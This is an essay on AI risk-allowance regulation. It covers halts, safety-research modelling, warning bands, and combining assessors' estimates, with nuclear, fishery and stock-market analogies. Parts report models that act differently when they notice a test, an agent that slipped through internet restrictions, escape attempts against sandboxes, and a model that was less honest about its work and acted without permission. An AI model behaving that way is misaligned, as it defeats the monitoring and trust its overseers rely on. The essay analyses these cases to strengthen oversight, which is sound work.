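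Assessors can return allowance that they deducted in advance if the risk turns out to be smaller than expected. Under the rule for open weights, they deduct a model's whole future hazard from the developer's allowance on the day of release. If they expected that hazard to halve every two years and it instead halves every year, the total is 0.0087 rather than 0.017. They can return the difference to the developer, because nobody was ever exposed to that part of the risk.

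Carbon removal obligations let a company emit now if it commits to removing the carbon later, with interest on the debt. Such obligations suit AI badly. Someone else can remove a bankrupt company's emissions, but if a developer takes extra risk now in exchange for promised safety research and the research fails, nobody can offset that risk. A new allowance should therefore depend on safety work already finished. The interest is more worth copying. A regulator could deduct two units from any later grant for each unit of overshoot, so that a developer that halted late would end up with less total allowance than one that halted on time.

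There is a good case for granting more allowance after a halt. If that is ruled out, a halted company has little commercial reason to spend money on safety, and the public gives up whatever benefits better systems would have brought. The people who set the original allowance may also have known very little about those benefits. But a lower hazard does not by itself justify resuming. Someone who accepted at most a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has no reason to accept another 5 percent merely because the added risk could have been 10 percent.

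### How fast safety research could lower the hazard

The size of the second allowance needed depends on how much hazard researchers can remove during the halt. Gan built his model to determine when a regulator can promise both a monthly ceiling on hazard and a limit on delay, but his equations can also give the size of this allowance.

He treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the stock halves the hazard. Each month the stock grows by

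σ · y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s / 0.05)

and s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5 percent, y equals 1 and the stock grows by σ, which Gan sets at 0.086. This is the same figure as the 8.3 percent monthly cut in hazard used earlier. The first 0.5 stands for what a company learns without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second part has diminishing returns. A company that moves all its compute to safety research uses 20 times the usual amount but learns only 2.74 times as fast.

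At the end of Gan's takeoff period, the best model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so researchers have to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, or about 5.8 halvings. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months before rounding. At the usual 5 percent share, it would take about 47 months. A developer cannot shorten this by pausing at a different time or changing the order of its research, because the model needs the same amount of safety knowledge either way.

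Gan allows 30 months in total, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus a year of delay to represent the time a rival needs to catch up. The 17.2 months fit within that limit, but they would grow to more than 30 if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, and no rule could then meet both requirements.

He then describes a policy he calls learn-then-replay, which comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. After that, it develops capability at the original full speed, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the developer has four times as much, and capability research needs 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research.

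This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. The result holds only if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, and he calculates the 8 percent at exactly that level. Customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30, so over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning are enough and the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

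An 8 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.083, so a sector that followed this policy from the start would get through the takeoff without exhausting a 10 percent allowance. A sector that waited for the allowance to run out would do worse, and Gan's formula for the effect of a pause gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose development runs at full speed until the allowance is gone, after about ten months. All compute then goes to safety research for a year, after which development continues along the path it would otherwise have taken.

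| What a month of the pause teaches, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe from the start of the pause to the end of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| As much as he assumes | 11 percent |
| Half as much | 32 percent |
| A quarter as much | 52 percent |
| Nothing | 76 percent |
| No pause at all | 72 percent |

If researchers learn nothing, the pause slightly increases the cumulative hazard, because existing models add state hazard during the extra year. Even in the most favourable case, finishing the takeoff would add 0.12 to the cumulative hazard, so the sector would need a second allowance somewhat larger than the first.

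Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the 8 percent is not a forecast of what a halt would achieve. The more robust result is that a year of safety research usually protects people more if it comes early, because it then covers more of the dangerous period.

There is an exception, which might seem to favour waiting until the allowance runs out. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and some early findings may not apply to later models. Gan tests a case where safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge fades. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, close to the point at which a 10 percent allowance would run out. But waiting helps only a little. In that case the late pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe and an immediate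 one leaves 30 percent. (These pauses keep serving customers, so they learn more slowly than learn-then-replay.)

A developer could try to earn a new allowance without delaying any capability by moving compute from customers to safety research. Gan models this in a companion paper, with most of the compute moved early on and capability research kept on schedule. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. A starting chance of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. These are large reductions for a modest loss of services, but both remaining risks exceed a 10 percent allowance.

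### Gains that should not count

Some safety gains would have happened without any effort from the developer that claims them. In Gan's model, a year of research with the usual share of compute spent on safety cuts later hazard by 64 percent, but a year with no dedicated safety compute still cuts it by 40 percent. A company that claimed credit for the full 64 percent would not have earned much of it. Carbon markets have the same problem when they pay landowners to preserve forests that nobody planned to cut down.

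The cause of a reduction in hazard matters most when a regulator divides a new allowance among companies. If the shares depend on each company's safety gains, assessors should compare its hazard with what it would have been without the extra safety work, and not credit it for adopting a method that a competitor published. The separate decision about whether the whole sector may resume should depend on the level of hazard, regardless of its cause, because a month at 0.5 percent is equally dangerous whoever lowered the hazard.

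A more serious problem is that safety gains on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. Suppose researchers have cut hazard by a factor of 57, and half of their knowledge stops working as capability rises. Because hazard falls exponentially with knowledge, the reduction would shrink from a factor of 57 to about 7.5. Learn-then-replay would then stay within the ceiling only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. Without that loss of knowledge, 0.69 times the assumed productivity would be enough.

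OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without asking the user for permission. Although the two models came less than a month apart, a regulator who had granted a new allowance because of GPT-6 Astra's test results would have been relying on evidence that did not hold for its successor. However, OpenAI's tests did catch the regression before release, which is some evidence that developers can check whether safety carries over from one model to the next.

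Repeated renewal could also make the limit meaningless, even if every application is honest. Each time, the developer can show its hazard is lower than before, so the next 10 percent allowance seems easier to justify than the last. As calculated earlier, a sector that used up ten such allowances in a row would have only about a 35 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

One remedy is to make each renewal half the size of the one before. If the first allowance is 0.105, all later ones together can never exceed another 0.105, and the total probability can never exceed 19 percent. A developer could keep going for a long time under this rule, but only if it cut its hazard about as fast as its allowances shrank. Legislators could still vote to abandon the schedule, but they would have to do so openly instead of approving a series of extensions that each looked small.

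### Tests for resuming

Granting a new allowance requires a test of whether the hazard has fallen, most likely a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy. Developers resuming after a halt need to make that argument before training the next model, because training itself creates step hazard.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

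The guidelines first ask developers to avoid teaching models bad behaviour, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures. Developers would clean their training data and penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They would hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders so that training does not teach it to conceal its intentions. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds above which the run may not go ahead. This tracking matters for earning a new allowance because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would make the hazard look lower than it is.

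Other measures assume that training will sometimes fail. Developers would use their own models to attack the sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) and keep tamper-proof records of what the models do. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each of several senior managers could veto a run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate data or grade other models, so they can undo the effects.

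thezvi calls the full list a good aspiration and doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on listing known risks, and he would count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right about attempts. If only successful escapes count, better sandboxes will improve a model's record while the model itself stays as dangerous as before, and that record may not hold for a model clever enough to get out.

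The guidelines are also too narrow to serve as a test for a new allowance. They cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company, so they leave out most of the state hazard. A developer could follow them closely without estimating how much risk remains, and a regulator would need that estimate to know how much of an allowance the run would use.

OpenAI had already faced a decision of this kind in August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company explained that before going ahead, it wanted more evidence of alignment from the smaller runs it still allowed, and confirmation that its safeguards worked.

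OpenAI's new monitoring began with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of such a case. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A model could therefore go on misbehaving for about an hour. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would help if nobody responds, but not if staff respond and take too long to decide.

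The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The checks were sensible, but OpenAI did not say in its August announcement what result would have kept the run on hold. Without a pass mark set in advance, outsiders could not tell whether the models had met a standard or the company had decided it had waited long enough.

Less than a month after the restart, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The agent may not have been part of the run that restarted in August. Still, OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, and the evidence it gathered had not shown that one of them would fail.

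OpenAI then relied less on evidence about the models' behaviour and more on cutting off their access. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet connection, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the present state of alignment research and monitoring. Engineers can check whether a cluster has a connection much more easily than whether a model is trustworthy. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out, which tests the barrier against the capabilities it must withstand now, though a stronger model could still find a gap they missed.

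By November OpenAI had started using safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews cover some of the state hazard that the September guidelines left out. They also suit a new allowance, because a regulator could release a portion of it at each stage.

Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the same claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Each of these claims could prove false, so they are better tests than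 a general request for evidence of alignment. A halt that waited for this kind of assessment would have to last at least four months, but only ten days passed between OpenAI's August announcement and the restart.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something close to earning back for the whole industry. Under the capability limits they put forward on 30 November, the permitted level could rise as trust in safety methods grew. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the test for crossing the first limit would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models, because OpenAI has found this harder as capabilities increase. Monitorability is a reasonable first test, since most other evidence about a model depends on it. But a developer can closely monitor a model that is still dangerous, so passing this test would not show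 that the hazard had fallen.

Whatever the test, a regulator would be wise to hold back most of a new allowance at first. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff, when models are strongest, so a developer could pass every review for the first 15 months and still face most of the danger. Releasing the allowance in portions would let assessors repeat the tests on each stronger model and withhold the next portion if the safety gains had not carried over.

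## Warning bands or a single hard limit

Releasing a new allowance in portions gives assessors several chances to stop a developer before it is used up. The original allowance could work the same way. Under a single hard limit, developers follow ordinary rules until the running total reaches the limit, which triggers one severe response, such as a full stop. Under warning bands, milder restrictions begin earlier and tighten as the total rises.

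A hard limit leaves less to argue about, because everyone knows the number and what happens when the total reaches it. With warning bands, a developer can dispute the count or ask for an exemption at every boundary, and a company that has argued its way out of two mild restrictions may expect to do the same with the last one.

The main argument for warning bands is that they give companies time to verify customers, agree on backup plans with hospitals and move staff to safety work. A regulator who has already slowed development also knows whether companies obey and whether assessors can measure the result. Without that experience, the regulator's first real decision is whether to halt a whole industry, and few officials would want to do that based on an estimate.

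*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends setting thresholds before development begins, partly because some safeguards take a lot of time and money to build. Warning bands and a single hard limit are both set in advance, but only bands make companies start building those safeguards before they reach the limit.

### Bands in nuclear maintenance

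American nuclear plants already use risk bands. Before maintenance that takes safety equipment out of service, the operator must assess how much risk the work adds. NUMARC 93-01, an industry guideline that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses, offers one way to do this, which is to multiply the increase in the yearly rate of core damage by how long the work will last.

| Probability of core damage added by one planned job | Response |
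|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Normal work controls |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Consider what the numbers leave out, and take steps to manage the risk |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Do not normally begin the job voluntarily |

(These figures come from Revision 4D; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now endorses Revision 4F.)

Suppose a repair raises the rate of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year. If the repair takes a week, it adds about 1.9 in a million to the probability of core damage and falls in the middle band. If it takes three days, it adds about 0.8 in a million and needs only normal controls. The guideline's suggestions for the middle band include laying out parts beforehand, working around the clock and postponing other work near the backup systems. The band is useful because these steps are inexpensive and don't require cancelling the repair.

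The bands apply to each job, not to a yearly total. Fifty jobs that each add 0.9 in a million would together add 45 in a million without ever leaving the lowest band. The guideline asks plants that routinely enter the middle band to consider assessing the combined effect, but it sets no annual total at which maintenance must stop. It also urges great caution whenever the rate of core damage exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, however briefly. An AI rule could likewise combine bands for accumulated risk with a threshold for the rate of risk, since a sector can be using up its allowance dangerously fast while most of it is still left.

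Warning bands are useful only if the risk estimates behind them are accurate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, objects that plants' risk assessments assume full compliance with safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. A tenfold error is enough to put a job in the wrong band. Estimates of AI risk are much less certain, so a schedule with many narrow bands would mostly respond to noise.

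### Hawaii's turtle caps

Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery, which catches swordfish, sometimes hooks or entangles sea turtles. The National Marine Fisheries Service, also called NOAA Fisheries, puts an observer on every boat and for years closed the fishery until January once the fleet had caught a set number of either of two species. The main changes and closures, mostly from NOAA Fisheries' *Sea Turtle Interactions in the Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery*, were these:

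| Date | Loggerhead cap | Leatherback cap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 17 | 16 | Closed on 20 March after 17 loggerheads |
| 2010 | 46 | 16 | No closure |
| November 2011 | 17 | 16 | Closed on 18 November after 16 leatherbacks |
| November 2012 | 34 | 26 | Service raised both caps |
| May 2018 | 34, then 17 | 26 | Closed by court order after 33 loggerheads |
| March 2019 | 17 | 26 | Closed after 17 loggerheads |
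| September 2020 | None | 16 | Service removed one cap and lowered the other |

The 2006 closure shows how strictly a hard limit can be enforced. According to the Western Pacific Fishery Management Council, which advises on the rules, boats had used only 40 percent of that year's fishing certificates when the fishery closed. The service used an emergency rule to remove the seven-day wait before closure, because the fleet might have exceeded the cap during that week.

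The cap was much easier to change. A National Marine Fisheries Service notice recounts that a court made the service return the loggerhead cap to 17 in 2011. The service doubled it the next year. Environment Hawai`i's *Court Orders Closure of Swordfish Fishery to Protect Loggerhead Turtles* reports that the 2018 closure order came from a court-approved settlement with environmental groups. The same settlement cut the cap back to 17. The closure still looks like a result of the cap, and fishery officials quoted in Civil Beat (2018) presented it as a success of turtle management.

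In September 2020, the fleet had caught 13 loggerheads and was likely to reach 17 before the October peak of the swordfish season. The service removed the loggerhead cap and waived the usual 30-day delay so that the fishery could stay open (final rule, Federal Register, 2020). It had a scientific reason to remove the cap because the loggerhead population was growing by about 2.3 percent a year. But AI developers close to a limit would also have new evidence that their models were safer than expected, and officials would feel the same pressure to accept it quickly. One protection would be to let any increase in the limit take effect only after a delay that nobody can waive.

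The 2020 rule replaced the loggerhead cap with limits on each trip. A boat that catches five loggerheads or two leatherbacks must return to port and may not fish for swordfish for five days. With travel, it loses at least seven to ten days of fishing. If it reaches a limit twice in a year, it may not fish for swordfish again that year. In 2018, 16 percent of trips accounted for 58 percent of the loggerheads caught, and the service's simulations suggest that a limit of five per trip would have reduced that year's total by 30 percent. Trip limits act earlier than a fleet cap and penalize the boat that caught the turtles.

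The service kept the hard cap for leatherbacks, whose numbers were falling by about 6 percent a year, and lowered it from 26 to 16. The fleet's highest yearly count since then, through 2025, was 11, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles*. The service relaxed the limit only for the other species, which could recover from losses. An irreversible catastrophe is closer to the leatherback case, which is a reason to keep a hard limit even in a system with bands.

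### The rush before a limit

A limit can also change what people do as they approach it. The best evidence comes from stock markets, many of which have circuit breakers that halt trading after a large fall in prices. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day.

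China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 with a tighter first threshold of 5 percent. It halted trading on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Critics said the thresholds were too low and too close together, so that the first halt sped up the market's fall towards the next threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can happen. Investors who hold shares when trading halts can't sell if bad news arrives. Some therefore sell early, which lowers the price, brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper's model compares a market with a circuit breaker to an otherwise identical one without it, so it can separate the effect of the breaker from that of the bad news.

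Chen and his co-authors then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market neared a threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The data support the model but don't prove that the breaker caused the selling, because falling markets are often volatile anyway. Chen recommends wide thresholds in volatile markets, and notes that the four US halts of March 2020 came without obvious signs that the market had stopped working.

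AI developers would have a similar motive to hurry. A developer that expects a stop gains by training its next model before then. A shared allowance makes this worse. Suppose the remaining allowance is 0.012 in cumulative hazard and three companies each plan a training run that would add 0.006. Only two runs fit, so each company wants to start first and may cut its safety testing to do so. If haste raises the hazard of each run to 0.009, two runs would exceed the remaining allowance by 0.006.

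A separate allowance for each company would end the race for the last portion, but companies could still have a reason to hurry. If a company's existing models add 0.001 a month, waiting six months uses 0.006 of its allowance, as much as the whole training run would use. The company might reasonably prefer to train sooner.

A rush to start AI training runs before a halt would at least be slower than a rush to sell stocks. Investors can sell in seconds, while a frontier training run takes weeks or months and occupies large data centres. A regulator could require approval for each run and deduct the run's expected hazard from the allowance on approval, so that companies could not reserve part of the allowance by starting early. It could approve the runs with the best safety cases instead of the earliest applications. Companies could still bring forward work that is too small to need approval.

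The trigger could also depend on how fast developers are using up the allowance. In the market model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt that depends on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect. The AI equivalent would tighten restrictions whenever the sector's monthly hazard rose above a set rate, so developers who hurried would trigger the restrictions sooner.

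Developers could still hurry before each boundary, but bands split the motive to rush among several boundaries. A company has less to gain by beating a rule that slows its research than by beating one that ends it. What the company may do after reaching a boundary also matters. Environment Hawai`i's *Hawai`i Longliners Lose Challenge to Settlement over Loggerhead Turtles* reports that when Hawaii's fleet came within five loggerheads of its cap one June, the industry association's president worried less about a race for the last swordfish than about boats switching to tuna and exhausting the tuna limit.

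An easy alternative also weakens the incentive to be careful. Steve Martell, a scientific adviser to the fishery council, argued in Environment Hawai`i's *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles* that fishers had little incentive to avoid turtles if they could move to an equally profitable fishery once they reached a limit. Similarly, a developer that could earn nearly as much from existing models during a freeze would not rush to finish work before it, but would not try very hard to postpone it either.

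### Stopping before the allowance is gone

Under either design, development has to stop before the allowance runs out, because models that stay in use will keep adding hazard. If they add 0.017, as in the earlier illustration, development must stop when the total reaches about 0.088 to stay within an allowance of 0.105.

The order has to come earlier still, because companies need time to carry it out. If H is the hazard counted so far, λ the current monthly hazard, d the delay in months, T the hazard expected after the stop and A the allowance, the regulator should order the stop when

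H + d · λ + T ≥ A

The table is based on a delay of one month. As before, a fifth of the hazard is assumed to come from existing models and to halve every six months once development ends.

| Sector's hazard before the stop | Added during the delay | Added after the stop | Total at which to order the stop | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.078 | 7.8 months |
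| 2 percent a month | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 2.5 months |
| 3 percent a month | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.8 months |

At a hazard of 3 percent a month, the regulator has to reserve more than three quarters of the allowance. At 4 percent, the reserve would exceed the allowance, and development could not safely begin. A hard limit at a fixed total would stop development far too late when the hazard is high, so assessors need to recalculate the stopping point as the hazard changes.

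Hawaii's fishery needs almost no reserve for this purpose, because crews must pull their gear from the water as soon as they are told of a closure, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service still set the leatherback cap at 16 captures a year, about a quarter below the 21 that its scientists had judged would not endanger the species.

### An illustrative schedule

A regulator could combine the two designs by placing warning bands below a hard limit. The following schedule does this for an allowance of 0.105, using the responses described in earlier sections. All the hazard figures are invented.

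| Hazard counted so far | What the rule requires | Hazard per month | How long the band lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | Ordinary safeguards; companies prepare for a halt | 0.010 | 4 months |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | Approval for each frontier run, and long waits before new models may help with research | 0.005 | 4 months |
| 0.06 to 0.085 | Capability freeze | 0.003 | About 8 months |
| 0.085 to 0.105 | Full stop, except for approved work that lowers risk | 0.002, halving every six months | No end, if the forecast holds |
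| 0.105 or more | Withdrawal of deployed models, in ranked order | As low as possible | Until a new allowance |

The stop comes at 0.085 instead of 0.078 because each month of delay adds only 0.003 to the total risk once capabilities are frozen. If the hazard after the stop fell more slowly than expected, companies would have to begin withdrawing models before the total reached 0.105.

This schedule allows less development than a single hard limit. Suppose each change takes effect at once, existing models add a hazard of 0.002 a month throughout, and the rest of the hazard rises in proportion to the speed of development. With a single limit at 0.088, companies get 8.8 months of full-speed development. Under the bands, they get four months at full speed and four at three eighths of it, equivalent to 5.5 months at full speed. Most of the loss comes from the extra hazard from existing models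 over a longer schedule.

In return, the full stop comes after about 16 months instead of nearly nine, so researchers have longer to make models safer. The calculation leaves out any fall in hazard from that research, and including it would favour the bands. A regulator who doubted that safety researchers would learn much in the extra months, or who expected companies to dispute every boundary, might still reasonably prefer the single limit.

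### When a jump in capability skips a band

The schedule works smoothly only if the total climbs in small steps. Suppose the total is 0.035 when a company finishes a model far more capable than anyone expected. Assessors conclude that building it added 0.03, which takes the total to 0.065, past the second band and into the freeze. The company has already started using the model, so the sector's monthly hazard from existing models rises to 0.01.

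A single limit at 0.078 would not yet apply, so development would continue at full speed. The bands do better, but not well enough, because a freeze lets companies keep using the new model and the total would reach 0.085 in two months. If a full stop then began and the hazard halved every six months, existing models would add another 0.087, bringing the total to about 0.17, or a roughly 16 percent probability of catastrophe.

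To fix this, the rule should base the response on the forecast as well as the count. On the day of the discovery, the 0.065 already counted plus the 0.087 expected after an immediate stop comes to 0.152, far above the allowance. The rule should therefore require the company to withdraw the new model without trying milder steps first. If the company withdrew it within a month and development stopped, the final total would be 0.065 + 0.010 + 0.017, or 0.092. The company would have a little over two months before even withdrawal came too late, and it could act much faster if it had not yet released the model to customers.

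A bigger jump could exhaust the allowance before anyone noticed. If building the model had added 0.08, the total would already be 0.115, and neither bands nor a hard limit would have prevented the overshoot. Something like Hawaii's trip limits might help. Observers count turtles while the boat is still at sea, and assessors could test a model at intervals during training and pause the run once it had added, say, 0.01 to the total. These tests would detect abilities that emerge gradually, but not ones that appear only when the finished model gets better tools or more time to reason.

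If a model behaves inexplicably or turns out much stronger than forecast, the company should suspend it before assessors work out which band applies. NUMARC 93-01 takes a similar approach to unexpected equipment failures at nuclear plants. It asks staff to redo the risk assessment, but without delaying the operators who are restoring the equipment.

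## Declaring an allowance exhausted when estimates disagree

Any such schedule requires an estimate of the monthly hazard, and assessors' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose three assessors study the same companies and estimate the sector's hazard at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent a month. A 10 percent allowance would last 105 months under the first estimate, 10.5 months under the second, and about one month under the third.

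A spread that wide is plausible. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the prediction of a government overthrow that soon as an outlier, and reports that even most people who fear AI takeover expect such extreme risks to be years away. Assessors also start from different evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points.

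### Turning several estimates into one date

A halting rule has to settle in advance how to combine the estimates. The table applies five methods to the three assessors.

| Method | Combined hazard per month | How long the allowance lasts | Easiest way for a developer to gain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7 percent | 2.8 months | Discredit the most worried assessor |
| Median | 1 percent | 10.5 months | Win over the middle assessor |
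| Geometric mean | 1 percent | 10.5 months | Find one assessor with a tiny estimate |
| 75th percentile | 5.5 percent | 1.9 months | Add sympathetic assessors |
| Highest estimate | 10 percent | About 1 month | Keep worried people off the panel |

If each assessor is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean has the best claim to be correct, because it is the hazard the public should expect. But nine tenths of it comes from the most worried assessor. If that assessor wanted a halt, claiming 30 percent would bring one within about a month. A developer who persuaded the same assessor to lower the estimate from 10 percent to 2 would make the allowance last more than ten months instead of 2.8. Persuading the least worried assessor to go down to zero would add less than a day.

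Using the median estimate removes the reward for exaggeration, because the size of the highest estimate doesn't affect it. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect a real danger that only one assessor has found. The developer needs to persuade only a majority of the assessors that the risk is low. If the middle assessor lowers their estimate to 0.2 percent, the allowance lasts more than four years.

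The regulator calculates the geometric mean of three estimates by multiplying them and taking the cube root. This suits quantities that people misjudge by factors of ten, but one very low estimate can greatly reduce the result. If the least worried assessor estimates a monthly risk of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the allowance lasts 105 months. An estimate of zero makes the mean zero, so the allowance never runs out.

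A single low estimate has little effect on a cautious percentile, but the result depends on who is on the panel. With three assessors, the 75th percentile lies halfway between the two higher estimates, at 5.5 percent. Adding four assessors who each estimate 0.1 percent would lower it to 0.55 percent, and the allowance would last 19 months.

If the most worried assessor's estimate decides when to halt, adding optimists to the panel can't delay the halt. But larger panels then tend to halt sooner even when the risk is the same, because they are more likely to include a gross overestimate. If each assessor independently has a one in ten chance of making one, the chance of at least one is 27 percent for a panel of three and 65 percent for a panel of ten.

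The arithmetic mean seems to me the best of the five methods, provided that anyone whose estimate is far from the rest must defend it to the other estimators. The mean gives weight to a single high estimate, which the median does not.

### Pressure on the assessors

The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average. Assessors with employee-level access would each forecast a company's risk over a stated future period, and the government would average their forecasts. It would use the same weights for every company so that officials couldn't favour one through the weights, but the choice of weights can still greatly change how long the allowance lasts. If the most worried of the three assessors had a weight of a tenth instead of a third, and the other two shared the rest equally, the allowance would last seven months instead of 2.8.

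The project expects companies to press the assessors to find their AI safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand that pressure. Bias would also be hard to prove, because an assessor who shades an estimate from 2 percent to 1 has made a judgement call, whereas an auditor who took a bribe to miscount computing power has got a fact wrong. A government could use the same vagueness to punish a company it disliked.

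METR's work shows how this pressure works even when nobody acts in bad faith. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR admits that it depends on good relations with companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic could veto a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

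Under an averaging rule, the power to veto an estimate would be very valuable to a developer. If the developer could exclude the 10 percent estimate, the mean of the other two would be 0.55 percent and the allowance would last 19 months. Assessors therefore need access and publication rights that the developer can't revoke, whoever appoints them.

Koessler and her co-authors suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that AI helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another the chance that it helps them release it. This makes it hard for any one assessor to adjust an answer to produce a particular total. But errors in the steps multiply. If five assessors each put their step at two thirds of its true probability, the true overall probability is 7.6 times their combined estimate. Even people who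 agree on the estimate for every step may disagree about whether those steps cover the main danger.

Regulators can't score assessors on their takeover predictions, but they can score them on forecasts of nearer events. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR has since put Anthropic's overall acceleration at a factor of about two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A record of such forecasts could help regulators decide how much weight to give each assessor's estimate, although someone who forecasts the speed of research well may still misjudge the chance of a takeover.

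### Two errors and the level of proof

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can halt the sector when the true risk was low and the allowance was not spent, or let it continue when the risk was high and the allowance was gone. Let F be the cost of a needless halt, M the cost of wrongly continuing until the next decision, and p the probability that the allowance is spent. Halting has the lower expected cost when

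p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly halting and wrongly continuing are equally harmful, the regulator should halt once the allowance is more likely than not to be exhausted. If wrongly continuing is nine times as harmful, a 10 percent probability of exhaustion is enough to halt, and if it is 99 times as harmful, 1 percent is enough.

After three months, the most worried of the three assessors estimates a cumulative hazard of 0.30, and the others estimate 0.03 and 0.003. Only the first total exceeds the limit of 0.105. If the assessors are equally credible, the probability p that the allowance is exhausted is one third, and halting is right if wrongly continuing would do more than twice as much harm as a needless halt. After eleven months, two of the three totals are over the limit and p is two thirds. A rule that follows the highest estimate halts once one total passes the limit, while a rule that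 follows the median waits for a second, so choosing how to combine the estimates also sets the level of proof required for a halt.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety the more serious and irreversible the harm. For loss of control, that favours halting on weak evidence. But a needless six-week delay to one training run is far less disruptive than needlessly withdrawing every deployed model. A regulator could therefore order a short halt at a 10 percent probability that the allowance is exhausted, use the time to gather evidence, and require something closer to 50 percent for a long halt.

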